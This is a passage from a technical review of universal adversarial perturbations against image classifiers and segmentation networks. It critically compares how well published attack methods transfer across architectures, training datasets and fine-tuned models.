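Over five runs of PSP-UAP, the transfer rates in the table had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.4 points. TRM-UAP varied a little more, by up to 1.9 points on the same networks and 2.6 on four newer ones. PSP-UAP's ten-point lead over TRM-UAP in average transfer is therefore far too large to be chance. Its half-point lead with GoogLeNet as the source is too small to mean anything, although Lee and colleagues present it as better transferability.

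Repeated runs show only part of the uncertainty, because each run uses the same trained copy of a network and the same code. Published rates for one method can differ much more between papers than between runs. Lee and colleagues list a rate of 82.11% from GoogLeNet to VGG-19 for SGA-UAP, which uses ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues ran the method for their 2025 paper and got 74.80% for the same pair.

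A fooling rate also doesn't measure how far a pattern pushes an image past a boundary between labels. Liu measured this with a margin, which is the highest score of any wrong category minus the score of the right one. If the right category scores 12 and the highest wrong one scores 9, the margin is −3. If the pattern changes these scores to 8 and 10, the margin becomes 2 and the label is wrong. Among photographs that the target had classified correctly, TRM-UAP produced larger margins than GD-UAP and Cosine-UAP in most source-target pairs, and its advantage was clearest on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

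### Newer convolutional networks and higher limits

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3. PSP-UAP's transfer rate among these four networks averaged 56.1%, 14 points lower than among the five older networks. TRM-UAP averaged 45.0%, although its poor result on MobileNet-v3 makes that comparison somewhat unfair. With the four newer networks as sources and the five older ones as targets, PSP-UAP averaged 65.9%. The older networks are easier targets, so tests that use only them overstate how well these patterns transfer to networks in general.

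Lee and colleagues also varied the perturbation limit on the four newer networks. The table gives averages over four white-box rates and twelve transfer rates.

| Limit | PSP-UAP, white-box | PSP-UAP, transfer | TRM-UAP, white-box | TRM-UAP, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.6% | 43.4% | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 56.1% | 70.2% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 96.1% | 81.7% | 93.0% | 67.7% |

Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 nearly doubles the transfer rate of both methods. For PSP-UAP, the gap between white-box and transfer rates is about 23 points at limits of 8 and 10 but falls to 14 at a limit of 16, partly because the white-box rate cannot go much higher. PSP-UAP at a limit of 8 transfers about as well as TRM-UAP at 10, so raising TRM-UAP's limit by two units improves transfer about as much as switching to PSP-UAP. Rates measured with different limits are therefore not comparable.

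Lee and colleagues show examples in which artifacts are more noticeable at the higher limit of 16, and they warn that a universal pattern is most visible in large plain areas, such as sky or a bare wall.

### Do ImageNet images improve transfer?

Attacks that use ImageNet images get higher white-box rates, but their patterns often transfer less well. The table compares the methods on the five older networks at a limit of 10. AT-UAP-S is the version of AT-UAP that uses images, and DM-UAP is Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method.

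| Method | Uses ImageNet images | Average white-box rate | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSP-UAP | no | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| TRM-UAP | no | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| AT-UAP-U | no | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| IntriUAP | no | 81.1% | 49.4% |
| DM-UAP | yes | 95.9% | 64.3% |
| SGA-UAP | yes | 95.9% | 63.9% |
| AT-UAP-S | yes | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| 2016 method, re-run | yes | 69.4% | 39.8% |

PSP-UAP transfers better than SGA-UAP in 14 of the 20 pairs. The largest difference is from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, where PSP-UAP reaches a rate of 74.10% and SGA-UAP reaches 49.02%. DM-UAP reaches 49.97% on that pair. SGA-UAP does better mainly when GoogLeNet is the source and between the two VGG networks.

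The methods differ in more than their use of real images, so their results don't show that real images harm transfer. PSP-UAP, for example, also transforms its stand-in images, which helps transfer. The two versions of AT-UAP are more closely comparable, and there, using ImageNet images raises the white-box rate by 7 points and the transfer rate by only 1. The images seem to help this method mostly with features specific to the source model.

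With the activation objective, real images can improve transfer. Mopuri and colleagues computed GD-UAP patterns on ResNet-18 and VGG-13 and tested each pattern on the other network. Replacing the noise with training images raised the transfer rate from 39.14% to 43.92% for VGG-13 to ResNet-18, and from 44.70% to 60.86% in the other direction. PSP-UAP's advantage therefore probably comes from its transformations and objective, and its patterns might transfer even better if they were computed with real images.

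Methods that use images can also be designed specifically to improve transfer. At each step, DM-UAP makes small changes to the source network's weights so that it fits the current photographs better. It then adjusts the photographs to improve the fit further, and updates the pattern against the changed network and photographs. Because the weights keep changing, the pattern cannot rely on their exact values. On the five older networks, DM-UAP had an average transfer rate of 64.3%, compared with 56.1% for SPGD, a simpler method that does not change the weights or photographs. With only 500 images, DM-UAP's transfer rate was 59.4%.

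Another option is to compute one pattern on several networks at once. Zhang and colleagues optimized a DM-UAP pattern on AlexNet and VGG-16 together. It fooled GoogLeNet on 66.34% of images, about nine percentage points more than the pattern from VGG-16 alone. On ResNet-152 it reached 51.48%, which is only 1.5 points more than the VGG-16 pattern and well below what PSP-UAP achieves from VGG-16 alone.

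### ConvNeXt and vision transformers

All the targets so far were convolutional networks from 2012 to 2019. Lee and colleagues also used the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer DeiT3 as sources and targets. The table shows the rates for PSP-UAP, and its last column is the average for the five older networks.

| Source | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3 | Five older networks |
|---|---|---|---|
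| ConvNeXt-B | **86.57%** | 13.94% | 59.49% |
| DeiT3 | 19.98% | **9.54%** | 43.05% |

The pattern from ConvNeXt-B works very well on its source and moderately well on the older networks, but hardly at all on DeiT3. The pattern from DeiT3 barely affects DeiT3 itself, but it changes more than 40% of the older networks' labels. TRM-UAP's DeiT3 pattern shows the same contrast: it changes 6.73% of the labels on DeiT3 and 36.01% on the older networks.

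Universal patterns can fool transformers, despite DeiT3's low white-box rate. Ye and colleagues used ImageNet images and a different objective, which was to make a photograph's features just before the final layer as unlike the original ones as possible. Their pattern had a white-box rate of 85.58% on DeiT-B, an earlier transformer. Cosine-UAP, which makes the same comparison on the final scores, reached 69.25% on that network, so the choice of objective matters a lot. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found white-box success rates of around 90% for both transformers and convolutional networks.

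PSP-UAP works on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that was trained much like recent transformers and uses several of their components. Modern training alone therefore does not make the activation objective fail. The most likely explanation, given by Lee and colleagues, is that the objective suits convolutional networks. A vision transformer typically has only one convolution layer, which turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, so a method that raises the outputs of convolution layers has little to act on. The evidence is incomplete, because the successful attacks differed from PSP-UAP in their use of images as well as their objective, and DeiT-B's training differs from DeiT3's. Running PSP-UAP on DeiT-B and the method of Ye and colleagues on DeiT3 would help separate these factors.

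### Why transformers are hard targets

Strong patterns made with other objectives also fail on transformers, so the activation objective cannot explain why patterns from other networks fail there. Ye and colleagues tested patterns from six convolutional networks and three sizes of DeiT on all nine networks. The table gives the average transfer rates, excluding white-box rates.

| Source | Convolutional targets | DeiT targets |
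|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 63.1% | 20.4% |
| DeiT networks | 42.3% | 28.7% |

Patterns transfer poorly to transformers, even from other transformers. The six patterns from convolutional networks fooled DeiT-B, the largest of the three transformers, on only 13 to 15% of images. The highest fooling rate between two DeiT networks was 36.79%.

Studies of other attacks have found the same asymmetry. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tests perturbations made separately for each image and reports much lower success from Inception-v3 to a vision transformer than in the opposite direction. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, a universal pattern made using a vision transformer fooled ResNet-101 on 98.28% of images, but one made using ResNet-101 fooled the transformer on only 23.12%. Those patterns change few pixels, so their rates are not comparable with the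 ones above.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that transformers rely less on fine, high-frequency detail than convolutional networks do, and suggests that this helps to explain why attacks carry over better from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. A pattern from a convolutional network may have little effect on a transformer if it consists mostly of fine detail.

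However, some convolutional networks are just as hard to fool. The sparse patterns from DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, EfficientNet-B0 and a vision transformer fooled EfficientNet-B3 on only 9 to 10% of images. ConvNeXt-B also resisted the DeiT3 pattern much better than the older convolutional networks. Removing convolutions does not guarantee resistance either. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* reports transfer rates above 95% to MLP-Mixer, which splits images into patches as a transformer does but uses neither convolution filters nor attention.

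Transfer also depends on how the models were trained. ViT-B and DeiT-B have nearly the same architecture but were trained differently. With DM-UAP, patterns from ViT-B fooled the five older convolutional networks on 54.58% of images on average, and patterns from DeiT-B fooled them on 39.50%. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that the target model's training had a similar effect, using visible patches made for convolutional networks instead of faint patterns. A patch fooled one version of ViT-B on 66.40% of images and another, trained on a larger dataset, on 40.04%.

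*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) argues that early claims that transformers are more robust often came from unfair comparisons between large, heavily trained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. When size and training were matched, convolutional networks could equal or beat transformers against strong attacks on single images. The results above rarely come from networks matched in this way, so they cannot show how much of the resistance to transfer comes from architecture and how much from training.

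The DeiT3 pattern's 43.05% fooling rate on older networks may be due more to how easily those networks are fooled than to the search on DeiT3. The DeiT-B pattern of Ye and colleagues fools DeiT-B nine times as often as the DeiT3 pattern fools DeiT3, but it fools the same five older architectures on only 48.1% of images. Even the unoptimized texture of Liu, Ji and colleagues fooled older networks on 23 to 46% of images. Testing such a texture and the DeiT3 pattern on the same copies of the networks would show how much the search on DeiT3 adds.

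## Transfer between networks trained on different datasets

The transfer rates so far all come from pairs of networks trained on ImageNet. An attacker often does not know which photographs a target was trained on, so it also matters whether a pattern works on networks trained on different data. Mopuri and Garg reported in 2017 that their patterns do, and called them "triply universal" because one pattern works on many images, on several architectures trained on the same dataset, and on networks trained on another dataset.

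Two experiments bear on this, and they are easy to confuse because both use ImageNet and Places-205, the collection of scene photographs:

- In the transfer test, the attacker computes a pattern on an ImageNet network and then uses it against a network of the same architecture trained on Places-205.
- In the wrong-image test, the attacker computes the pattern on the target network itself, but searches with photographs from the wrong dataset or with none. The pattern never moves to another network, so the result says nothing about transfer.

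### Moving a pattern from ImageNet to Places-205

Mopuri and Garg ran the transfer test on three architectures, for their own Fast Feature Fool and for the 2016 method, which uses training images. They do not report the fooling rates on the Places networks, only the absolute difference between the ImageNet and Places rates. The last column below gives the Places rates implied by these differences.

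| Network | Method | Rate on ImageNet | Change | Implied rate on Places-205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | Fast Feature Fool | 80.92% | 18.59 | 62.3% |
| CaffeNet | 2016 method | 93.3% | 30.05 | about 63% |
| VGG-16 | Fast Feature Fool | 47.10% | 3.96 | 43.1% or 51.1% |
| VGG-16 | 2016 method | 78.3% | 18.89 | about 59% |
| GoogLeNet | Fast Feature Fool | 56.44% | 6.10 | 50.3% or 62.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 2016 method | 78.9% | 24.50 | about 54% |

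For the 2016 method, the rates almost certainly fell, because a rise would take them above 100% on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, and to 97% on VGG-16. For Fast Feature Fool, the table's caption mentions a "larger drop" on CaffeNet, so the rate fell there, and the wording suggests that the other two rates also fell. But the table prints absolute values, and there was little reason to do that if every rate had fallen.

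The CaffeNet result also involves a small change of architecture, because the Places version of that network was an AlexNet. Mopuri and Garg attribute the larger drop to this difference. It may also have affected the results of the 2016 method, which likewise change most on CaffeNet.

Fast Feature Fool concludes that patterns made with training images quickly lose effectiveness on a network trained on other data, and that its own patterns transfer far better. The reported changes in fooling rate support this, but the final rates they imply mostly do not. On the Places networks, the 2016 patterns still changed about as many labels as Fast Feature Fool's on CaffeNet and clearly more on VGG-16. On GoogLeNet, the order depends on the sign missing from the reported change. The 2016 patterns lost more partly because they started higher. Fast Feature Fool's patterns did keep a larger share of their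 original rate (77% on CaffeNet, against 68%), so they do seem less tied to ImageNet. But an attacker cares about the final rate, and the data-free method has no clear advantage on that measure.

### What the small change leaves out

The 6-point change on GoogLeNet does not show that the new training data had little effect on the pattern's success, because the two GoogLeNets are not equally easy to fool. In a separate experiment, Mopuri and Garg ran Fast Feature Fool directly on the Places GoogLeNet, and the resulting pattern changed 78.08% of the network's labels. Neither they nor Mopuri and colleagues, in the longer 2018 paper, compared this figure with the transfer result.

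| Pattern made on | Tested on | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet GoogLeNet | ImageNet GoogLeNet | 56.44% |
| ImageNet GoogLeNet | Places GoogLeNet | 50.3% or 62.5% |
| Places GoogLeNet | Places GoogLeNet | 78.08% |

The published change compares the first two rows. The loss from transfer is the difference between the last two rows, which is 28 points if the rate fell and 16 if it rose. On CaffeNet, a direct pattern reached 87.61%, 25 points more than the transferred one. There is no direct result for VGG-16 on Places. The Places networks are easier to fool with this method, so the published change hides much of the loss from transfer.

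For GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, changing the training dataset lowers a pattern's fooling rate about as much as changing the architecture, or somewhat less. On ImageNet, Fast Feature Fool patterns from the other four architectures fooled GoogLeNet 63% as often as its own pattern did. The pattern from the ImageNet GoogLeNet fooled the Places GoogLeNet 64% or 80% as often as the pattern made from the Places network itself. For CaffeNet, the figures were 54% across architectures and 71% across datasets.

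Neither paper reports how often random noise changes labels on the Places networks. Noise changes about 10% of labels on the ImageNet GoogLeNet. The rate could well be higher for the Places GoogLeNet, since the patterns made on that network fooled it more easily, but the transferred patterns probably still change far more labels than noise does. The 2018 paper does not repeat the transfer test, so there is no comparable figure for GD-UAP.

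### The right network with the wrong photographs

In the wrong-image test, the attacker has the target network's weights. The 2016 method used 10,000 photographs from the other dataset, Fast Feature Fool used no data, and GD-UAP used random noise in the range of real pixel values.

| Target network | 2016 method, wrong photographs | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 73.09% | 80.92% | 87.02% |
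| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 28.17% | 56.44% | 71.44% |
| CaffeNet, Places-205 | 77.21% | 87.61% | 88.61% |
| GoogLeNet, Places-205 | 52.53% | 78.08% | 83.37% |

Both data-free methods beat the 2016 method on all four networks. This is good evidence that the same method works on networks trained with different data, because Mopuri and colleagues ran GD-UAP in the same way on both datasets. But it is no evidence that a single finished pattern works across those networks, since the pattern behind the 83.37% was made on the Places GoogLeNet and nobody reports its effect on any other network.

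Across the two experiments, access to the target network's weights did not help the 2016 method on GoogLeNet. With ImageNet photographs, the method reached 52.53% when run on the Places GoogLeNet itself and about 54% when run on the ImageNet GoogLeNet and then transferred. On CaffeNet, access to the target's weights added about 14 points, though the slight change of architecture may account for some of that.

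The poor 28.17% result comes mainly from the 2016 method's objective rather than from the difference between Places-205 and ImageNet. With a different objective, Zhang and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet almost as often using photographs from Places365, a larger successor to Places-205, as they did using ImageNet photographs.

### From ImageNet to small pictures

In *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested transfer on three more datasets: Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets contain images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 categories respectively.

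Their method, TSC-UAP, started from an observation about a pattern for ResNet-50. The pattern fooled 80.3% of ImageNet images, usually by making the network see coral. It had a clear coral texture in the corners but not in the centre. When they copied a small piece of the corner texture four times over the centre, the rate rose to 84.3%. TSC-UAP builds this into the search:

1. Start with a small patch instead of a full-size pattern.
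2. Repeat the patch in a grid until it fills the image, and add the result to the photographs.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch, and update only the patch.

With a grid of 8 by 8 copies, the white-box rate on ResNet-50 rose to 92.73%, and the transfer rate from ResNet-50 to VGG-19 rose from 53.03% to 80.13%. The smaller search space also helps when training images are scarce. With ten images, the grid raised the white-box rate on ResNet-50 from 22.03% to 71.72%.

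Huang and colleagues made the patterns in the cross-dataset test with 1,000 ImageNet training images, so these patterns are not data-free. They also applied the grid to a data-free version of Cosine-UAP, which raised its white-box rates by 5.2 points on average, but they tested that combination only on ImageNet. The table shows the fooling rates for the patterns without a grid. For the CIFAR networks, they shrank each pattern to the size of the CIFAR images.

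| Target's training data | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (white-box) | 80.30% | 82.44% | 66.05% | 94.08% |
| Places365 | 39.14% | – | – | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.81% | 71.92% | 63.20% | 89.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.52% | 89.33% | 69.43% | 87.58% |

The fooling rates on Places365 are 41 and 58 percentage points below the white-box rates, a much larger drop than Mopuri and Garg found on Places-205. The CIFAR networks were often easier to fool than the Places365 networks, and two of them were fooled more often than the networks on which the patterns were made. Full-size scene photographs look more like ImageNet images than CIFAR's tiny pictures do, so one would expect the Places365 networks to be easier to fool if distance from ImageNet weakened a pattern.

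But some of the CIFAR networks seem to be extremely fragile. The finest grid has 32 copies of the patch in each direction, each 7 pixels wide. Shrinking the pattern from 224 pixels to 32 should turn every copy into one pixel of the same colour, leaving only a faint, uniform tint. On CIFAR-10, this grid changed 6.05% of the labels on ResNet-50 and 6.55% on DenseNet-121, about what one would expect of a tint, but 88.04% on VGG-19 and 82.72% on MobileNet-v2. If a tint can change that many labels, a high rate on these two networks is very weak evidence about the ImageNet pattern.

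Huang and colleagues report that grids raise the cross-dataset rates by 15 to 25 points on average. For that figure, they tested six grids on each target, including the version without a grid, and counted only the best. The choice of grid can matter a great deal. MobileNet-v2 on Places365 had rates of about 21% with grids of 8 and 16 copies per side and 64.94% with 32. An attacker who cannot test on the target would not know which grid to use.

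### Networks that started from ImageNet weights

Many networks for specialized tasks are first trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, which means training continues on a smaller dataset. A perturbation transferred from the original network to the fine-tuned one is therefore applied to a network that was trained on new photographs but keeps much of the original's structure.

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, a 2020 study from Nanjing University, Ant Financial and Tsinghua University, tested GD-UAP patterns on such networks. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories) and an insurer's private collection of images related to allergic reactions to cosmetics. The insurer's images show products, irritated skin, medical records and chat records, and their categories do not overlap with ImageNet's.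 Each cell gives the error rate on clean images, followed by the published error rate under GD-UAP.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | Cosmetics insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 10.08% → 18.81% | 15.31% → 23.41% | 13.28% → 18.78% |
| VGG-16 | 9.81% → 17.23% | 15.27% → 24.17% | 12.69% → 17.60% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.23% → 18.09% | 13.71% → 22.13% | 10.63% → 18.97% |

The study calls the second figure a fooling rate, but it is probably an error rate. The fast gradient sign method, another attack in the same table, scores slightly above the clean error in all twelve tests. An attack with almost no effect would score that way if the figures were error rates, but its fooling rate would be close to zero. If they are error rates, GD-UAP added only 5 to 10 points of error. It beat the 2016 method in all nine comparisons, by 2 to 5 points, which supports the view that patterns made without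 training images are less tied to ImageNet. The study's own attack scored higher still, at 22 to 30%, but it computes a new perturbation for every image.

The effects may have been so small, even though the targets had inherited ImageNet weights, because the GD-UAP patterns came from different trained copies of the networks than the ones the researchers fine-tuned. The researchers apparently downloaded the patterns, since they have no result for DenseNet-169, for which none was available. They also enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to fit the patterns, whereas Huang and colleagues shrank the patterns. The two studies' results for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, 17% and 89%, differ far more than the results for any two datasets within the Nanjing study.

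Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, controlled this better. They computed each pattern on the same pre-trained weights from which the targets started, then tested it on versions fine-tuned for ten datasets. Their source was a ResNet-101 pre-trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. They used a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on the usual scale, and they measured error rates. The best of three versions of Fast Feature Fool gave these results:

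| Fine-tuned on | Error rate with the pattern |
|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 85.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.74% |
| Textures | 63.24% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 57.11% |
| Food | 49.95% |
| Birds | 48.38% |
| Cars | 43.81% |
| Cats and dogs | 38.62% |
| House numbers | 12.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% |

The average error rate is 48.55%, compared with 43.86% for the 2016 method. The networks' error rates without any pattern ranged from about 2% to 29%, so the pattern didn't cause all of the error on the harder tasks. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a finished data-free pattern can carry over to many datasets, provided that the target network was derived from the source network.

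Ban and Dong's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the early layers least, which they found by measuring how far each layer's weights moved. They then searched for a pattern that raises the activations of the first layer only. It gave an average error rate of 66.89%, 18 points more than Fast Feature Fool, which acts on many layers. However, their search also used ImageNet images, so the improvement may not come only from the choice of layer. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) found similar evidence in vision transformers. A pre-trained network and its fine-tuned version computed more similar features for attacked images than for clean ones, which suggests that the weaknesses an attack finds in the pre-trained network survive fine-tuning.

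This makes fine-tuned targets a poor test of whether patterns transfer between datasets in general. A pattern may work on them because all networks learn similar early filters from photographs, or because the target still has the source's filters. Only tests on targets trained from scratch can separate these explanations. Mopuri and Garg do not say how their Places networks were trained.

### Does distance between datasets matter?

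ImageNet and Places-205 both consist of everyday photographs. ImageNet focuses on objects and Places-205 on scenes, but photographs in both show objects in scenes. The two founding papers do not measure how different the datasets are, and their results cannot show how well the perturbations transfer to a network trained on very different images.

Ban and Dong's ten datasets vary more, but their similarity to ImageNet does not explain the order of their error rates. Images of house numbers look unlike most of ImageNet, yet the error rate on them was low. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same kind of tiny photograph, but their error rates were 8.53% and 77.74%. The two differ most in their number of categories. A smaller perturbation may be enough to change the answer of a network that has to distinguish 100 categories than of one that has to distinguish ten.

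The number of categories also limits the rate in a more direct way. If a universal pattern forces its dominant label on every image, the images that already had that label do not count as fooled. With K equally common categories, the fooling rate is then

1 − 1/K,

which is 50% for two categories, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. When Huang and colleagues made patterns directly on CIFAR networks, their best rates were 90 to 91% on CIFAR-10 and 98 to 99% on CIFAR-100, almost exactly what the formula gives. A rate of 89% on CIFAR-10 can thus mean near-total success, while the same rate on ImageNet leaves room for improvement.

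Medical images are the most distant domain with relevant results. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, attacked networks that classify skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They computed the patterns on the medical networks themselves but used ImageNet photographs in place of medical images, so only the images were mismatched. With a pattern 4% as strong as an average image, they fooled Inception-v3 networks on about 80% of skin images and 50% of X-rays. The X-ray network has only two categories, and the pattern pushed nearly everything to "normal", so 50% is the limit given by the formula.

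Those networks had started from ImageNet weights. Minagi and colleagues also trained Inception-v3 from scratch on each medical dataset and attacked it with patterns twice as strong as before:

| Images used in the search | Skin lesions | Retina scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own medical images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| None (random pattern) | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

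On skin lesions and X-rays, attacks made with everyday photographs were now about half as effective as those made with medical images. On retina scans they were just as effective, even though none of the network's weights came from ImageNet. A wide gap between the photographs and the target's domain can therefore weaken an attack, but does not always. The label-changing algorithm may also have contributed to the weaker results, as it did for the 2016 method on GoogLeNet.

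No one appears to have published a comparable test of strictly data-free patterns, such as taking an activation-raising pattern from an ImageNet network and trying it on a medical or satellite-image network trained from scratch. The papers on newer data-free methods do not include one either. Lee and colleagues, for example, report transfer only between ImageNet networks.

There is therefore no curve of fooling rate against distance between datasets. To draw one, researchers would have to train the same architecture from scratch on several datasets, with the same image size and number of categories, and measure how far each dataset is from ImageNet. They would then test one ImageNet pattern on every network. They would also have to measure each network's fooling rate for random noise and for a pattern made directly on that network, because a transfer rate can be misleading without these comparisons,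 as it is for the Places GoogLeNet.

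## Segmentation and depth estimation: the same recipe on other kinds of network

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, but many other vision networks produce a value for every pixel, such as the kind of object it belongs to or its distance from the camera. An attack designed to change a label has to be reworked for a segmentation network, which outputs thousands of labels per image, and can't be applied directly to a depth network, which outputs none. GD-UAP's activation objective does not use the network's output, so Mopuri and colleagues could apply it to both kinds of network unchanged.

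They computed a separate pattern for each of four segmentation networks and two depth networks, and tested each pattern on the network it came from. These are white-box tests of whether the recipe works on other kinds of network, and they don't show whether a pattern made for one kind of network also works on another.

### Scoring a segmentation

A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a category. The four networks here use Pascal VOC's 21 categories, one of which is the background. The usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. For one category, it is the number of pixels in both the predicted region and the true one, divided by the number in at least one of them. Suppose a network marks 100 pixels as dog, the dog covers 80, and 60 pixels are in both regions. The union has 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120, or 50%.

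Mean IoU averages the IoU of every category with equal weight, so the background counts for only 1/21 of the score, although it covers about two-thirds of the pixels in the training images.

### The generalized fooling rate

The ordinary fooling rate needs a single label for each image. Mopuri and colleagues therefore define a generalized fooling rate, or GFR, that can use the standard metric of any task. Let M be a metric that runs from 0 to R, where R is a perfect score. Let ŷ be the network's output for a clean image and ŷ_δ its output once the pattern is added. Then

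GFR(M) = (R − M(ŷ_δ, ŷ)) / R.

Here M compares the network's output under attack with its own clean output, rather than with the correct answer as it normally would. The GFR is zero when the two outputs are identical, because M then equals R, and 100% when they have nothing in common. For a classifier, M is the share of images on which the two labels agree, so the GFR is the ordinary fooling rate.

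For example, suppose the network labels four pixels of a ten-pixel image as dog and six as background, and adding the pattern changes two of the dog pixels to background. The two outputs agree on two dog pixels out of four, an IoU of 0.5, and on six background pixels out of eight, an IoU of 0.75. The mean is 0.625. Since R is 1, the GFR is 0.375, or 37.5%.

This calculation doesn't use the correct labels. Suppose the dog covers only the two pixels that are still labelled dog. The clean output then had a mean IoU of 0.625 and the attacked output has a perfect 1, so the pattern made the network more accurate, but the GFR is still 37.5%. The ordinary fooling rate is also calculated without the correct labels.

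Measuring the change in output does not require the correct answer, so an attacker can do it on unlabelled photographs. GD-UAP uses such a measurement to decide when to stop. For the segmentation networks, it takes the measurement on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which lack per-pixel labels. ImageNet may be more closely related to these networks than it seems, since segmentation networks of this period usually started from classifiers trained on it.

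The generalized fooling rate (GFR) can only be calculated for a metric with a maximum score R. An average error in metres has no upper limit, so it has no R. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (2020) credits GD-UAP with GFRs for two such error metrics, but Mopuri and colleagues report the errors themselves and give the GFR only for a metric that counts pixels.

### Four segmentation networks

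The four networks follow two designs, FCN and DeepLab. FCN-Alex is built on AlexNet, FCN-8s-VGG and DL-VGG on VGG-16, and DL-RN101 on ResNet-101. The FCN networks were trained on 9,610 images and the DeepLab networks on 10,582. Mopuri and colleagues tested all four on the same 736 validation images.

The table gives the GFR for mean IoU, in percent. The last row is for a smaller set of training images with less background.

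| Pattern | FCN-Alex | FCN-8s-VGG | DL-VGG | DL-RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 14.29 | 9.24 | 10.66 | 8.8 |
| Pattern alone | 80.15 | 49.42 | 55.90 | 37.06 |
| Noise as stand-in | 86.57 | 55.04 | 58.96 | 35.6 |
| All training images | 85.96 | 61.15 | 44.82 | 58.62 |
| Less background | 89.61 | 67.19 | 66.68 | 56.61 |

The search used no input except the pattern itself, and it produced patterns that changed the output by 37% of the scale on DL-RN101 and 80% on FCN-Alex. Random noise of the same strength changed it by 9 to 14%.

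The next table shows mean IoU against the correct answer, so lower numbers mean more damage.

| Pattern | FCN-Alex | FCN-8s-VGG | DL-VGG | DL-RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 46.21 | 65.49 | 62.10 | 74.94 |
| Random noise | 45.72 | 64.34 | 61.13 | 73.42 |
| Pattern alone | 15.35 | 42.78 | 36.91 | 56.40 |
| Noise as stand-in | 10.37 | 39.08 | 35.41 | 58.66 |
| All training images | 10.64 | 33.61 | 44.90 | 37.45 |
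| Less background | 8.03 | 28.05 | 27.41 | 39.00 |

The pattern made without data reduces FCN-Alex to a third of its clean score and DL-RN101 to three-quarters. Random noise lowers each network's mean IoU by at most 1.5 points, even though its GFR is about 10%. Many of the changes that noise causes must therefore fall on pixels that were already wrong, or cancel out.

The damage also varies between images. Mopuri and colleagues show a photograph in which FCN-8s-VGG still outlines the people correctly under every version of the pattern. For another photograph, the four networks give similar outputs when the image is clean but very different outputs when each network's own pattern is added.

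### When training images make the pattern weaker

Mopuri and colleagues write that the GFR "monotonically increases" as the search gets more information about the training data, but in their results this holds for only one of the four networks, FCN-8s-VGG. On FCN-Alex, the GFR was 0.6 points lower with training images than with noise, and on DL-RN101 it was 1.5 points lower with noise than with the pattern alone. Differences this small could be due to chance, and there is no sign that they repeated the runs.

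DL-VGG is a clearer exception. Its GFR was 55.90% with no data and 44.82% with all the training images. Its mean IoU also fell further under the pattern made without data, to 36.91%, compared with 44.90% under the one made with training images.

Mopuri and colleagues blame the background, which covers 65.4% of the pixels in the training images. A pattern optimized on these images is fitted mostly to background, so it is less effective against the 20 kinds of object, which make up 20/21 of the score. To test this, they selected 2,833 training images that were less than half background, which reduced the background's share to 33.5%. On DL-VGG, the GFR rose from 44.82% to 66.68%, even though the search used only about a quarter as many images.

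But the background cannot be the whole explanation. FCN-8s-VGG has the same backbone as DL-VGG, yet it was easier to fool with the full set of training images than with noise. On DL-RN101, the full set did slightly better than the selected one. The same imbalance therefore hurt the search badly on one network but little or not at all on others, and the reason is not clear from the published results.

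### Stronger attacks on segmentation

An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each image does far more damage. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) pick a random wrong category for each object pixel and change the image, in up to 200 steps, until the network gives the wrong answers. This left FCN-Alex with a mean IoU of 3.98% and the VGG version of FCN with 4.09%. The best patterns GD-UAP made without training images left the two networks with 10.37% and 39.08%.

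The perturbations of Xie and colleagues are also much fainter. On their measure of average strength per pixel, the perturbations score about 0.0026 on FCN-Alex. A pattern with every value at the limit of 10 would score 0.068, 26 times as much. A universal pattern therefore needs to be much stronger because it has to work on every image.

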